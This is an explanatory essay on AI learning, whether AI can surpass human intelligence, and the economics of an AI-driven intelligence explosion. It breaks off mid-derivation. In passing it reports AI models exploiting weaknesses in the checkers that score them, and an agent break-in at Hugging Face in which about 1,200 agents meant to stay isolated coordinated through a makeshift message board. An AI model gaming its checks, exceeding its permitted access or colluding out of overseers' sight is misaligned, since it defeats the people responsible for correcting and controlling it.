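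*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports a direct exception to the rule that a model can't alter its own weights while it runs. The researchers gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers and a way to run itself. The model diagnosed a cause of its errors and edited the weights responsible, without any training run. Its accuracy on new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. Smaller models in the same family made no edit or damaged themselves. This is a recent claim by the people who built the system, and the model still needed someone or something to grade its answers.

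Researchers disagree about whether AI should learn by changing its weights or from what is in its context. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, found that on an adversarial task, changing the weights led to better transfer and less forgetting than in-context learning. Mirtaheri and colleagues found the opposite in their four environments. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) offers a way to reconcile such results by treating continual learning as several abilities, one of which a method can provide without the others. In its comparison, prompt-based methods adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later ones. Reinforcement learning during use coped best with facts that had changed, although unreliable feedback could disrupt it.

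People in the industry disagreed about how hard continual learning would be. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it less difficult than it seems, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas expected a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, considered it a major obstacle. The work published in 2026 doesn't fully support either side. Models can now learn after training in several ways, all of them partial, but the strongest published results for leading models still come from systems whose weights don't change.

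### How much data each needs

People and models differ greatly in sample efficiency, which is how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of data. A child in a talkative household hears perhaps 10 million words a year. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about a million times what the child hears in a year.

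- Child: 10 million words × 10 years = 100 million words
- Model: 15 trillion tokens × 0.75 ≈ 11 trillion words
- Ratio: 11 trillion / 100 million ≈ 110,000

The model learns from about a hundred thousand times as many words as a ten-year-old does. The essay on Patel's site puts the difference in efficiency at a factor of a million. The exact number matters little because the model and the child don't end up knowing the same things. Unlike the model, the child can't write a contract in Portuguese or explain how a catalyst works. A fair comparison would measure how much text a model needs to speak as well as a ten-year-old.

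The SEAL results show this inefficiency on a small scale. Training the model on an unaltered passage raised its score on questions about the passage by less than one point, although it could answer them well when the text was in its prompt. People usually remember some of what they read, though not all of it.

A common reply, which is partly right, is that evolution did some of the child's learning. Hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped the structure of a baby's brain, while a network starts from random numbers, so pre-training would have to stand in for evolution as well as childhood. But evolution can't have passed on much knowledge directly. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, and only part of it concerns the brain. That is far too little to store what an educated adult knows. Evolution must mainly have supplied a good way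 of learning, which the critics say current AI lacks.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, thinks AI will probably match human learning efficiency fairly quickly, because humans show that it is possible. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo's self-driving cars needed. This example exaggerates the gap, because the teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. It is also hard to predict how long AI will take to reach human efficiency just from knowing that it is possible.

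Another reply, which doesn't depend on the future, is that what matters to a user is how quickly a model learns after its training, from the few examples in a prompt. By that measure, the gap with humans is much smaller. GPT-6 Astra's training was enormously inefficient, for example, but the resulting model learned new games efficiently in ARC-AGI-3.

This works best in areas where AI can easily make many wasted attempts, which the essay on Patel's site calls "grindable". A thousand agents can attempt the same coding problem at once, each in an identical copy of the software, and training can draw on all the attempts. They can't all practise on the same online shop, because it would detect and block them, so engineers have to build a copy of it first. The essay uses the labour this takes to explain why AI has improved more slowly at operating ordinary software than at programming, although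 results in both are easy to check. A person doesn't need the copies if they can learn from a single bad experience.

### Bodies, senses and models of the world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who founded Meta's AI research laboratory, has argued for years that text is the wrong place to start. His argument begins with a calculation of its own. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes per second, the child has received

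16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

through the eyes alone. That is about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. From this visual stream, and from touching and dropping things, the child learns that objects continue to exist when they are out of sight and that a cup pushed off a table will fall. People seldom write such things down because everyone knows them. A model that learns to predict text therefore learns what people say about the world, and LeCun thinks it gets only a shallow grasp of how the world works.

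Planning also requires an agent to predict what each possible action would lead to. For this it needs what LeCun calls a world model, an internal model of how situations develop. He thinks this model should predict an abstract summary of a scene, leaving out details such as how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind. Nobody can predict those movements, and a system that tries will waste its capacity on noise.

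LeCun developed the point about learning with Emmanuel Dupoux and Jitendra Malik in a paper of March 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, they describe two ways of learning, by observation (System A) and by action (System B). Learning by observation scales well but can't distinguish causes from correlations, while trial and error reveals causes but needs a vast number of trials. Animals combine the two, using what they have seen to choose which actions to try, and seeing new things as a result of acting. In current AI, the two happen in separate stages that engineers design by hand. They propose a third component, System M, to decide from moment to moment how to learn and from what.

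Counting what children see weakens the claim that they learn from very little. A child learns from a hundred thousand times fewer words than a model, but measured in bytes, the two receive similar amounts of data. Neither measure is satisfactory. Most visual input repeats from one second to the next. Children who are blind from birth also learn to talk and reason, so vision can't be essential to human intelligence. But they do have touch, hearing and a body that acts, all of which a language model lacks.

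Work on video and robots gives some support to LeCun's proposal. In June 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, a model that learned from over a million hours of internet video by predicting hidden parts of a scene in abstract form. After training on a further 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that had supplied none of its training data, though the tasks were short and simple. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced two months later, generates scenes that a user can explore in real time, but they stay consistent for only a few minutes. Systems like these are far from matching a child's ability to handle things in a kitchen, but they learned some regularities of the physical world mostly from video.

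Language models may also be weak at visual work for mundane reasons. The essay on Patel's site mentions two: pre-training includes far less good visual material than text, and video fills up a prompt much faster. If these are the causes, more data and longer prompts would help, though they won't be enough if LeCun is right. Even then, his argument would show limits in language models, not in machines generally, because he favours another method of building AI. And since AI research happens mostly on computers, a poor grasp of how physical objects behave may matter less there than in physical work.

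### Goals from outside

People have needs and curiosity before anyone gives them a task, and they pursue some aims for decades. An AI agent's goal typically comes from a user. The agent still has the goal in a functional sense, because it chooses actions to achieve the goal and tries another approach when one fails. An employee has a goal in the same sense when a manager assigns a project, and can still do the project well.

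In a stronger sense, having a goal means caring about it, or holding on to it without being asked to. There is no agreed test for whether an AI cares about a goal, and most agents stop pursuing one when the program that runs them stops. But a model can also have lasting tendencies that no user requested, such as persisting in the face of obstacles or exploiting a weakness in the checker that scores its work. Reinforcement learning can produce these tendencies because it rewards whatever leads to a passing score.

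Where an AI's goals come from makes little difference to its capability, as long as someone supplies good ones. *Continual Learning Exam* ranks learning systems in five tiers, which help show where the source of goals would begin to matter. In the lowest tier, fixed rules decide what the system learns from and when. In the fourth, the system designs and checks its own investigation of a research problem that someone else has set. The fifth is the first in which the system chooses the problems itself and revises its research agenda as results come in. The ranking places today's agents in the lowest tier, with signs of the second, so most of the distance to automated research has nothing to do with where goals come from. Choosing good problems takes research judgement, which does not obviously require hunger or ambition.

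The source matters more for what a system would do if it were free to choose. But the break-in at Hugging Face did real damage even though the machine had no ambitions, so a lack of ambition is not much of a safeguard.

### Resemblances

The difference between how people and machines learn can be exaggerated. The split between a language model's weights and its prompt resembles the one between long-term and short-term memory in people. Some of AI's failures also resemble human ones. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that once their agent had records of earlier tasks, it looked fewer things up, as an experienced worker would, but it also often skipped inspecting the new task and checking its own work. Reinforcement learning partly restored both habits.

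Other evidence comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. In July 2026, researchers reported a structure resembling a global workspace. In the theory of that name, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, the brain runs many specialised processes side by side, and a central workspace with limited capacity makes its current contents available to all of them at once. Some scientists think this broadcasting is what makes a thought conscious. If the finding holds up, the resemblance is in how information moves around inside the system. It doesn't follow that the model is conscious, and the differences in learning remain, since a network can share information internally without retaining any of it for the next day.

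### Where the difference favours AI

Some differences between AI and people make AI more powerful. The most important is that a company can copy a trained model. Educating a scientist takes more than twenty years, and the next scientist has to start from the beginning. A new copy of a model starts with everything the original learned, and making it takes only a file transfer and enough chips to run it.

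AI's poor sample efficiency matters less because a trained model can be copied. The essay on Patel's site notes that training is a one-time cost spread over billions of sessions. If a company trains a model on 11 trillion words and runs a million copies, that comes to 11 million words per copy, about as many as a child hears in a year. The model is very wasteful as a single learner, but it compares well with a school system on the cost of producing a million trained workers.

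Speed also helps. A program that needs far more practice than a person can still finish learning sooner if it practises fast enough. Transformer gives the example of AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours of training by playing against itself. In that time it played vastly more games than any grandmaster plays in a lifetime. This advantage depends on practice that can run at computer speed, as chess games can. A program that learns from month-long experiments still has to wait a month for each result.

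Copies can also share what they later learn, though not yet fully. If one agent writes down a useful procedure, every other agent can have the text in its prompt a moment later. Changes to the weights are harder to combine when each copy has learned something different, and trying to combine them risks catastrophic forgetting. A company can instead collect the records of all its copies and train the next version on them, which would give every new copy some of the experience of all the old ones. No group of people can pool its experience this way. But identical copies have the same blind spots, so one copy checking another's work will miss errors that a second person might have caught.

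## Does it make sense to say that AI will surpass human intelligence?

A language model that writes code faster than any programmer but can't remember its work the next day is better than a person in some ways and worse in others. Riemer and Peter infer that there is no single scale on which machines could surpass people, or people machines. An article in The New Atlantis about the technology writer Kevin Kelly makes the same argument about animals. It rejects the question of whether a dog, a crow or a chimpanzee is the most intelligent, because each has abilities that suit its own way of life.

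If this is right, "AI will surpass human intelligence" may be neither true nor false. Forecasts would also be weaker. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a graph of exponentially growing intelligence needs a quantity on its vertical axis, and without a single scale of intelligence there is no quantity to plot.

### Strange intelligence

Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. But there are enormously many goals and environments, and there is no correct way to list them or decide how much each counts. Whatever system someone uses to score a machine's intelligence, someone else can always build an equally plausible one that gives a very different result.

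The scale would be less arbitrary if all the abilities depended on a single faculty. Many psychologists think humans have one, called *g*, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that this applies to machines. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but nobody concludes that they have all the other abilities that such a score would suggest in a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also see no clear reason, even in people, to group solving verbal puzzles with recognising objects in a cluttered room. But leaving vision out of the definition of intelligence would exclude a large part of human thought and much of what AI researchers have worked on.

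They call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours, either in what it does or in how it does it, and they consider AI the strangest intelligence people have met so far. This is why they give little weight to its obvious blunders. In their view, a mistake that no child would make shows only that the machine has a particular gap. It would prove that the machine was far below us only if intelligence were a ladder, on which anyone who misses a low rung must also miss the higher ones. Likewise, a brilliant test score would guarantee that a machine had the lower abilities only if abilities were ordered in this way.

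Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, will mislabel it. Critics took this as proof that such programs had learned no real concepts, but in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people cannot see. People have comparable weaknesses, such as optical illusions, and we don't take these as proof that people lack intelligence.

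The argument works well against a precise overall score, but less well against comparison in general. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any plausible measure, so some comparisons give the same result however one weighs the abilities. How much information a single number loses also depends on how closely the abilities correlate, which researchers can measure. The Epoch index shows that they correlate closely among language models, but GPT-5's uneven profile shows that they don't once people are included. A ranking of models can therefore be informative even if one that includes people is not.

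The lack of a single scale of intelligence isn't reassuring either. Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes "savant systems" that far exceed people at some things and fall well short at others. She warns that AI may become superintelligent without ever going through a human-like stage, which could catch anyone who expects such a stage off guard.

### Chollet's case against an explosion

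François Chollet went further in an essay of November 2017, two years before he introduced the ARC puzzles. Chollet called it *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, and argued that the idea misunderstands both intelligence and systems that improve themselves. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is always intelligence for some kind of problem. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. An octopus is specialised in being an octopus, and a human in being human.
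2. A mind also needs the right body and upbringing. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days, and children who grow up without human culture never fully acquire language.
3. Circumstances limit what a mind can do, however good the brain. Otherwise people with extraordinary IQs would solve problems that others thought unsolvable, and they would take over the world.
4. Most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. Civilisation as a whole will build superhuman AI, and a single AI will be no more able than a single person to build something greater than itself.
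5. Civilisation has been improving its own problem-solving for a long time without exploding. Physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the fifty years before.

In an interview clip, AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet says that one can speed up any problem-solving process. He does not deny that self-improvement happens, but he expects no intelligence explosion because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

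### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He first objected that the theorem averages over every possible world, including worlds with no patterns at all, while ours has patterns. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and thought that citing it to show the limits of AI was "not a promising sign".

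Yudkowsky uses coin flips to show that one method can be more general than another. The simplest predictor always gives heads a 73% chance. It is perfect for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for most others. A better one is Laplace's rule, which after M heads and N tails puts the probability of heads at

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule starts by giving heads a 50% chance. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, about 67%. It can learn any fixed bias, and after a couple of hundred flips it does almost as well on the 73% coin as the predictor made for that coin. But if the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles at one third, while a person soon spots the pattern and predicts every flip. Each of these predictors can learn more patterns than the last, and Yudkowsky sees no reason for this progression to stop at humans.

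This is a good answer to the claim that there is no such thing as general intelligence, but it doesn't show that all intelligent systems can be ranked on a single scale. The predictors can be clearly ranked because each can do nearly everything the previous one can, and more. People and current AI systems can't be ranked this way, because each can do things the other can't.

Yudkowsky disputes the third step. He argues that differences between people reveal little about what is possible, because all humans have much the same brain. Even the cleverest chimpanzee never built a rocket, but humans did. AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, started without any human games and surpassed human knowledge of Go in three days. Yudkowsky accepts that a mind needs experience, but says this doesn't mean it needs much, or that getting it takes decades.

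The Go example is weaker than it looks because, as Lambert argued about AlphaGo, AI research has no check as simple as who won the game. Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that Go differs sharply from general reasoning, and asks why anyone should believe that. His question is fair, but it doesn't establish how far the lesson from Go extends.

To show the effect of bottlenecks, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster while their computers stay the same. He suggests that progress might speed up only fiftyfold, an illustrative figure not estimated from data, but that this would still be a huge change. Chollet claims that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially in practice, and Yudkowsky cites the growth of the world economy as a counterexample. It does refute the claim, but steady exponential growth does not amount to an intelligence explosion.

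Chollet's fifth step holds up best. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that science has not accelerated recently, but he blames human bureaucracy, which he would not expect to hamper a single unified agent. He offers no evidence for this in his reply. Their disagreement here is about whether each improvement makes the next one harder to find, which has little to do with the nature of intelligence. The first step has aged worse, because Chollet supported it by observing that the AI systems of 2017 were extremely specialised, and the leading ones no longer are.

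### A society instead of a single mind

Three members of a Google research team start from Chollet's idea that intelligence belongs largely to civilisation but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Their *Science* essay, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), argues that intelligence explosions have already happened several times. Each time, individuals formed a new kind of social unit that could think better than its members. Language let knowledge build up over generations without anyone having to rediscover it all. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions plan further ahead than any person in them. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts, for example, did not understand what the whole system did for the economy.

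They expect the next explosion to be social too, with billions of people working alongside a far larger number of AI agents. An agent facing a hard problem can already copy itself, give each copy a subtask and combine the results. They also expect people to join and leave such groups many times a day. On this view, nobody should be looking for a single machine that surpasses human intelligence.

Evans and colleagues draw some of their evidence from individual models. When DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B reason through a hard problem, the text they produce resembles a debate in which several participants question and check one another. Evans and colleagues report that this conversational structure improves the models' accuracy, which they tested by deliberately encouraging it. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers also makes the structure more common. This is evidence that considering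 a problem from several sides helps, but it is weaker evidence that intelligence requires a society, because a single model produces every voice in the debate.

It is also unclear how much it matters whether there are many minds or one. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that it makes little difference whether a system consists of one agent or a hundred, as long as it pursues goals coherently. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, partly because nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. But his 2014 book *Superintelligence* includes the idea of a collective superintelligence, which the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* summarises as a large number of smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current system across many very general domains. A social explosion would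 fit that description.

It would also fit the scenario of Chan and colleagues, in which one company runs an AI workforce equivalent to at least millions of top researchers. The essay in *Science* thus argues against one picture of an intelligence explosion but leaves room for a rapid one. Evans and colleagues say that humans will remain in the loop, but the history they describe doesn't show this, because earlier social units consisted of people only for lack of anyone else to join them.

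The number of minds matters more for controlling AI. Evans and colleagues compare today's method of correcting AI through human feedback to a parent raising a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They propose institutions instead, with defined roles and some AI systems auditing others. The break-in at Hugging Face shows why such oversight could matter. According to Chan and colleagues, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board.

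Evans and colleagues also ask what "human scale" means if human intelligence is already collective. The question is useful because any claim that AI will surpass humans has to specify which humans. An AI might outperform a typical adult but not the best specialists, or outperform every individual physicist but not the profession as a whole.

### Surpassing without a ladder

In 1998, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills and wisdom among those fields, as well as creativity in science. In his 2014 definition, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Both definitions let us compare the AI with people one domain at a time, such as mathematics and then persuasion, so neither requires a combined score.

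An entry on LessWrong, a discussion site, grades performance in each domain as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman or optimal. On this scale, a superintelligence must be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. The "optimal" grade is needed because some tasks have a ceiling. For example, no machine can beat a careful person at noughts and crosses, since perfect play always leads to a draw.

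In an invented example, systems A, B and C each have scores for five abilities, and the best humans score 60 on each. A higher score means better performance at that ability, but there is no natural way to compare a 60 for code with a 60 for writing.

| Ability | Best humans | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 60 | 90 | 90 | 95 |
| Writing code | 60 | 80 | 90 | 95 |
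| Explaining in writing | 60 | 50 | 80 | 90 |
| Judging research ideas | 60 | 30 | 70 | 80 |
| Learning on the job | 60 | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| **Average with equal weights** | **60** | **52** | **68** | **86** |

System A scores lower than people when all the abilities are weighted equally. But if theorems count for 40%, code for 30% and the other abilities for 10% each, it gets 69 and scores higher than people. Nothing in the table determines which weights are right, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection succeeds completely in this case.

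System B scores higher than humans on four of the five abilities and on average. But if learning on the job gets more than about 31% of the weight and the other four abilities share the rest equally, humans score higher overall. Someone who thinks lasting learning is central to intelligence can therefore reasonably deny that B has surpassed us.

System C wins with any weights. Its total can't fall below 70, its lowest score, and the human total is always 60. In general, if a is the AI's score, h the human score and w the weight for each ability, the AI's lead is

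lead = w₁(a₁ − h₁) + w₂(a₂ − h₂) + … + w₅(a₅ − h₅)

If every difference in brackets is positive, the sum is positive for any positive weights. If even one is negative, putting enough weight on that ability makes the sum negative. Mathematicians say that C dominates the human profile. Dominance gives "surpass" a clear meaning that doesn't require agreement on weights.

The truth of a sentence about surpassing therefore depends on both the system and the exact wording:

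| Sentence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI surpasses people at proving theorems." | True | True | True |
| "AI surpasses people at most of these abilities." | False | True | True |
| "AI surpasses people at all of these abilities." | False | False | True |
| "AI surpasses people overall." | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights | True with any weights |
| "AI surpasses people at projects that need all five abilities at a high level." | False | False | True |

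Bostrom's definition falls between B and C, because it requires superiority in "virtually all" domains rather than every one. This brings back some of the arbitrariness, since the result depends on how we divide up abilities. B leads in four abilities out of five, but if we divide those four into forty smaller skills and leave learning on the job as one, B leads in forty out of forty-one. We would also have to agree on how large a margin counts as "greatly exceeds".

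Whether AI dominates human intelligence depends on how finely one divides the abilities. A program might beat people at labelling ordinary photographs but lose to them on doctored ones, so the longer the list of tasks, the more likely people are to still lead at something. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such gaps will probably last as long as AI and human brains have different architectures, so they don't expect a system like C across virtually all intellectual tasks. Their prediction about technology could be right, but it doesn't make the idea of such a system incoherent.

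### What the objection rules out

The objection does rule out a single date on which AI overtakes human intelligence. Computers passed the best humans at chess in the 1990s and at Go in 2016, and they will pass humans at other abilities on different dates or never. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. AI leaders told Axios they had reached a different threshold, the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution. That threshold doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence.

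Comparing AI with humans by IQ makes no more sense than naming a date when AI will surpass them. An IQ score describes a person's position relative to other people, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A machine with an IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above average, which is too far for any human population to give the score meaning. "Ten times as intelligent" has a similar problem, because the ratio depends on the scale. The philosopher David Chalmers observes that an argument for an intelligence explosion that works on one measure of intelligence will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as a logarithmic measure.

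Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, also shows how to argue for an explosion without using the concept of intelligence. The argument uses two specific capacities, G and H. G amplifies itself, because a system with more of it can build systems with even more. Chalmers's example is programming ability. H is a capacity that people care about for its own sake, such as a particular kind of reasoning, and it rises when G rises far enough. If people can build a system whose G exceeds their own, and nothing intervenes, G will explode and H will rise as a result.

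Suppose each generation has 10% more G than the one before. A hundredfold increase then takes 49 generations, or seven if G doubles each time. But the gains might shrink with each generation. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that Chalmers and Bostrom assume more growth than the evidence supports. This dispute about growth would arise even if everyone agreed on how to measure intelligence.

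Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view is a stronger objection to the link between G and H. If different abilities are only weakly related in machines, programming ability might explode without much improvement in scientific judgement or in the ability to make peace. Chalmers takes this possibility seriously and calls it a correlation obstacle. He replies that the first system doesn't need to have H itself, as long as it can build another system that does. AlphaGo's programmers, for example, could not play Go nearly as well as their program.

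## How could AI that does AI research set off an intelligence explosion?

For AI companies, skill at AI research is the obvious candidate for Chalmers's self-amplifying capacity G. An AI with enough of this skill could speed up work on the next AI even if it were unlike people in every other way. How far this speedup would go depends on whether the supply of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

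### Rewriting oneself and building a successor

The term "recursive self-improvement" suggests a program that edits its own code, becomes smarter, and then uses that intelligence to edit its code again. Yudkowsky had something like this in mind in his 2008 essay *Recursive Self-Improvement*. He wrote that evolution designed the human brain and programmers design an AI, but after some point the AI could take over its own design. He expected a single system to get far ahead of everything else within weeks or even hours.

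AI companies usually use the term for something less exotic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it to mean an AI system that builds its successor with full autonomy. The successor can be an entirely new network.

Suppose a model with fixed weights spends three months on AI research. It writes training code, runs small experiments, discards the changes that don't help, prepares practice problems, and saves all the results in files. A training run then uses those files to produce a new model, which takes over the research. The old model has learned nothing lasting, as Riemer and Peter say, but the files contain everything the next model's training needs. The loop therefore works even though no model changes its own weights while in use.

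The model doesn't have to be human-like either, as long as it is good at AI research. Even narrow programs have contributed. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, mentions one from 2022 that found faster ways to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's computing time. It could do nothing else, and it was trained by reinforcement learning, much as AlphaGo was. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, says that researchers have long used AI to improve AI. It would be new for AI to do all or nearly all of the work.

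### How the loop works

Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they enlarge the effective workforce, which is the number of human researchers it would take to do the same work. That workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can use an improved model almost at once, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* also considers loops in which AI designs better chips or AI and robots build more of them. It estimates about a 50% chance that the software loop alone could sustain accelerating progress.

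The workforce could be enormous from the start. OpenAI has enough chips to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which is a working day for a person. So the number of researchers those chips could replace is

10 trillion / 500,000 = 20 million

Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. Even the low end, 2 million, is far more than the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies employ. But the estimate assumes that an AI as good as the best human researchers would cost no more to run than today's models, and that no tokens go to paying customers.

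The workforce would then grow as the software became more efficient. The price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, though part of that drop comes from cheaper hardware. Chan and colleagues estimate that at the current pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

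Engineers have long used computers to design better computers without causing an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues think AI may be different because it could take over more of the work. Faster design software leaves engineers with just as much to do by hand, so they soon limit the pace of progress. As AI replaces people at more research tasks, each improvement in AI speeds up a larger share of the research.

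The loop could slow because computing power or data runs short, because some tasks are hard to automate, or because training runs take months however clever the researchers are. The supply of internet data is on track to grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress beyond 2028. But reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks depends less on such data, and it suits AI research because an agent can change training code and measure whether the change helped. Chan and colleagues also discuss diminishing returns, where each improvement takes more work than the last. Economists have studied this problem in many industries, and its mathematics is more developed than that of any other part of the argument.

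### The mathematics of the loop

Let A be the level of software, measured so that doubling A halves the computing power needed for the same result. Chan and colleagues use a formula that economists developed for innovation in general, in which A grows at the rate

g = c · L^λ · A^(−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much additional labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they make progress less than twice as fast because they get in one another's way or duplicate work. The exponent β (beta) describes how fast good ideas become harder to find. If β is above zero, the same number of researchers achieve a smaller percentage improvement each year as the software gets better.

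As long as people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation, it depends on how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips. If each one needs half as much computing power, the company can run twice as many, so L is proportional to A. Setting A to 1 at the moment of full automation gives

g = g₀ · A^(λ−β)

where g₀ is the rate of progress at that moment. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1, continues at the same rate when r is exactly 1, and slows down when r is below 1.

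This means progress can speed up even though ideas are getting harder to find. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.5. Once the software is 100 times better, a further 1% improvement takes 100^0.5 = 10 times as much labour. But there are now 100 times as many AI researchers, so progress is 10 times faster. If β is 1.25 instead, then once the software is 16 times better, a further 1% improvement takes 16^1.25 = 32 times as much labour. The workforce has grown only 16-fold, so progress is half as fast.

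To find out how long this takes, note that when A grows at rate g, the rate itself grows in proportion to g:

dg/dt = (λ−β) · g²

Dividing both sides by −g² gives

d(1/g)/dt = −(λ−β)

So 1/g falls by the same amount every year. When progress is ten times as fast, 1/g has fallen from 1/g₀ to a tenth of that, a drop of 0.9/g₀. The time this takes is

t = 0.9 / ((λ−β) · g₀)

The table uses λ = 1 and a starting rate of 1.1 a year, at which software becomes about three times better each year.

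| β | r | What happens to the pace | How much better the software is by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Tenfold after 1.6 years | 100 times |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | Tenfold after 8.2 years | 10 billion times |
| 1 | 1 | Stays the same | – |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | Halves after 3.6 years | 16 times |

An r above 1 is therefore not enough for an intelligence explosion. When β is 0.9, the pace rises tenfold only after software has become ten billion times more efficient, and nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible. Chan and colleagues point out that r must fall below 1 at some point because computation has physical limits. Even when r is below 1, though, software can keep improving. In the last row, progress slows down, but software still becomes 16 times better in less than four years.

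The assumption that L is proportional to A is most natural if A measures how cheaply an AI model runs. Ord says that a formula with this assumption really describes an explosion of efficiency or labour, since it adds more researchers of the same quality. He regards it as a rough lower bound, because AI could also do research to make itself more intelligent. But nobody knows how to convert greater intelligence into a number of extra researchers. One brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones, and if so, the formula underestimates what more capable models would add.

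### Fast growth without a singularity

If r stays above 1, the formula predicts infinite progress at a definite date. With β at 0.5, that date comes 1.8 years after full automation, about ten weeks after the pace has risen tenfold. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. People who use such formulas usually think the formulas fit part of the process and stop applying before progress becomes infinite.

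Ord shows that the infinity also depends on treating improvement as continuous. But a model has to design and train its successor before the successor can contribute. He compares this to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Ord calls the length of each step the generation time, and for an AI that builds its successor, it may be months.

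If every generation takes at least a month, only a finite number can fit into a year. Each makes a finite improvement, so the total is finite too, however large the improvements become. Infinite growth by a fixed date requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough. Halving it each time is fast enough, as with the doublings on the 1960 population curve. But if the generations take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, so progress is still finite at any given date.

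Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent may be able to redesign its scaffolding in seconds, but such improvements would probably soon run out if the model itself didn't change. Better pre-training takes months, and a new method of making chips can take decades. He finds it plausible that progress would start at its present rate, accelerate as AI shortened the generation time, and then settle at a much faster but steady exponential rate until it approached a ceiling.

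This is a good argument against a literal singularity, but it leaves an intelligence explosion possible. Compressing years of progress into months requires only a large but finite speed-up. Ord himself warns that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

His analysis also implies that an explosion would be hard to recognise. Suppose an AI's capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, capability would never become infinite, even though the first months look like the start of a curve that does. Measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless we already know which formula the growth follows.

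### What AI's history suggests about r

If progress has been steady for years, the growth in research effort must have just made up for the growing difficulty. In the formula, this means that λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. It follows that

r = λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of L

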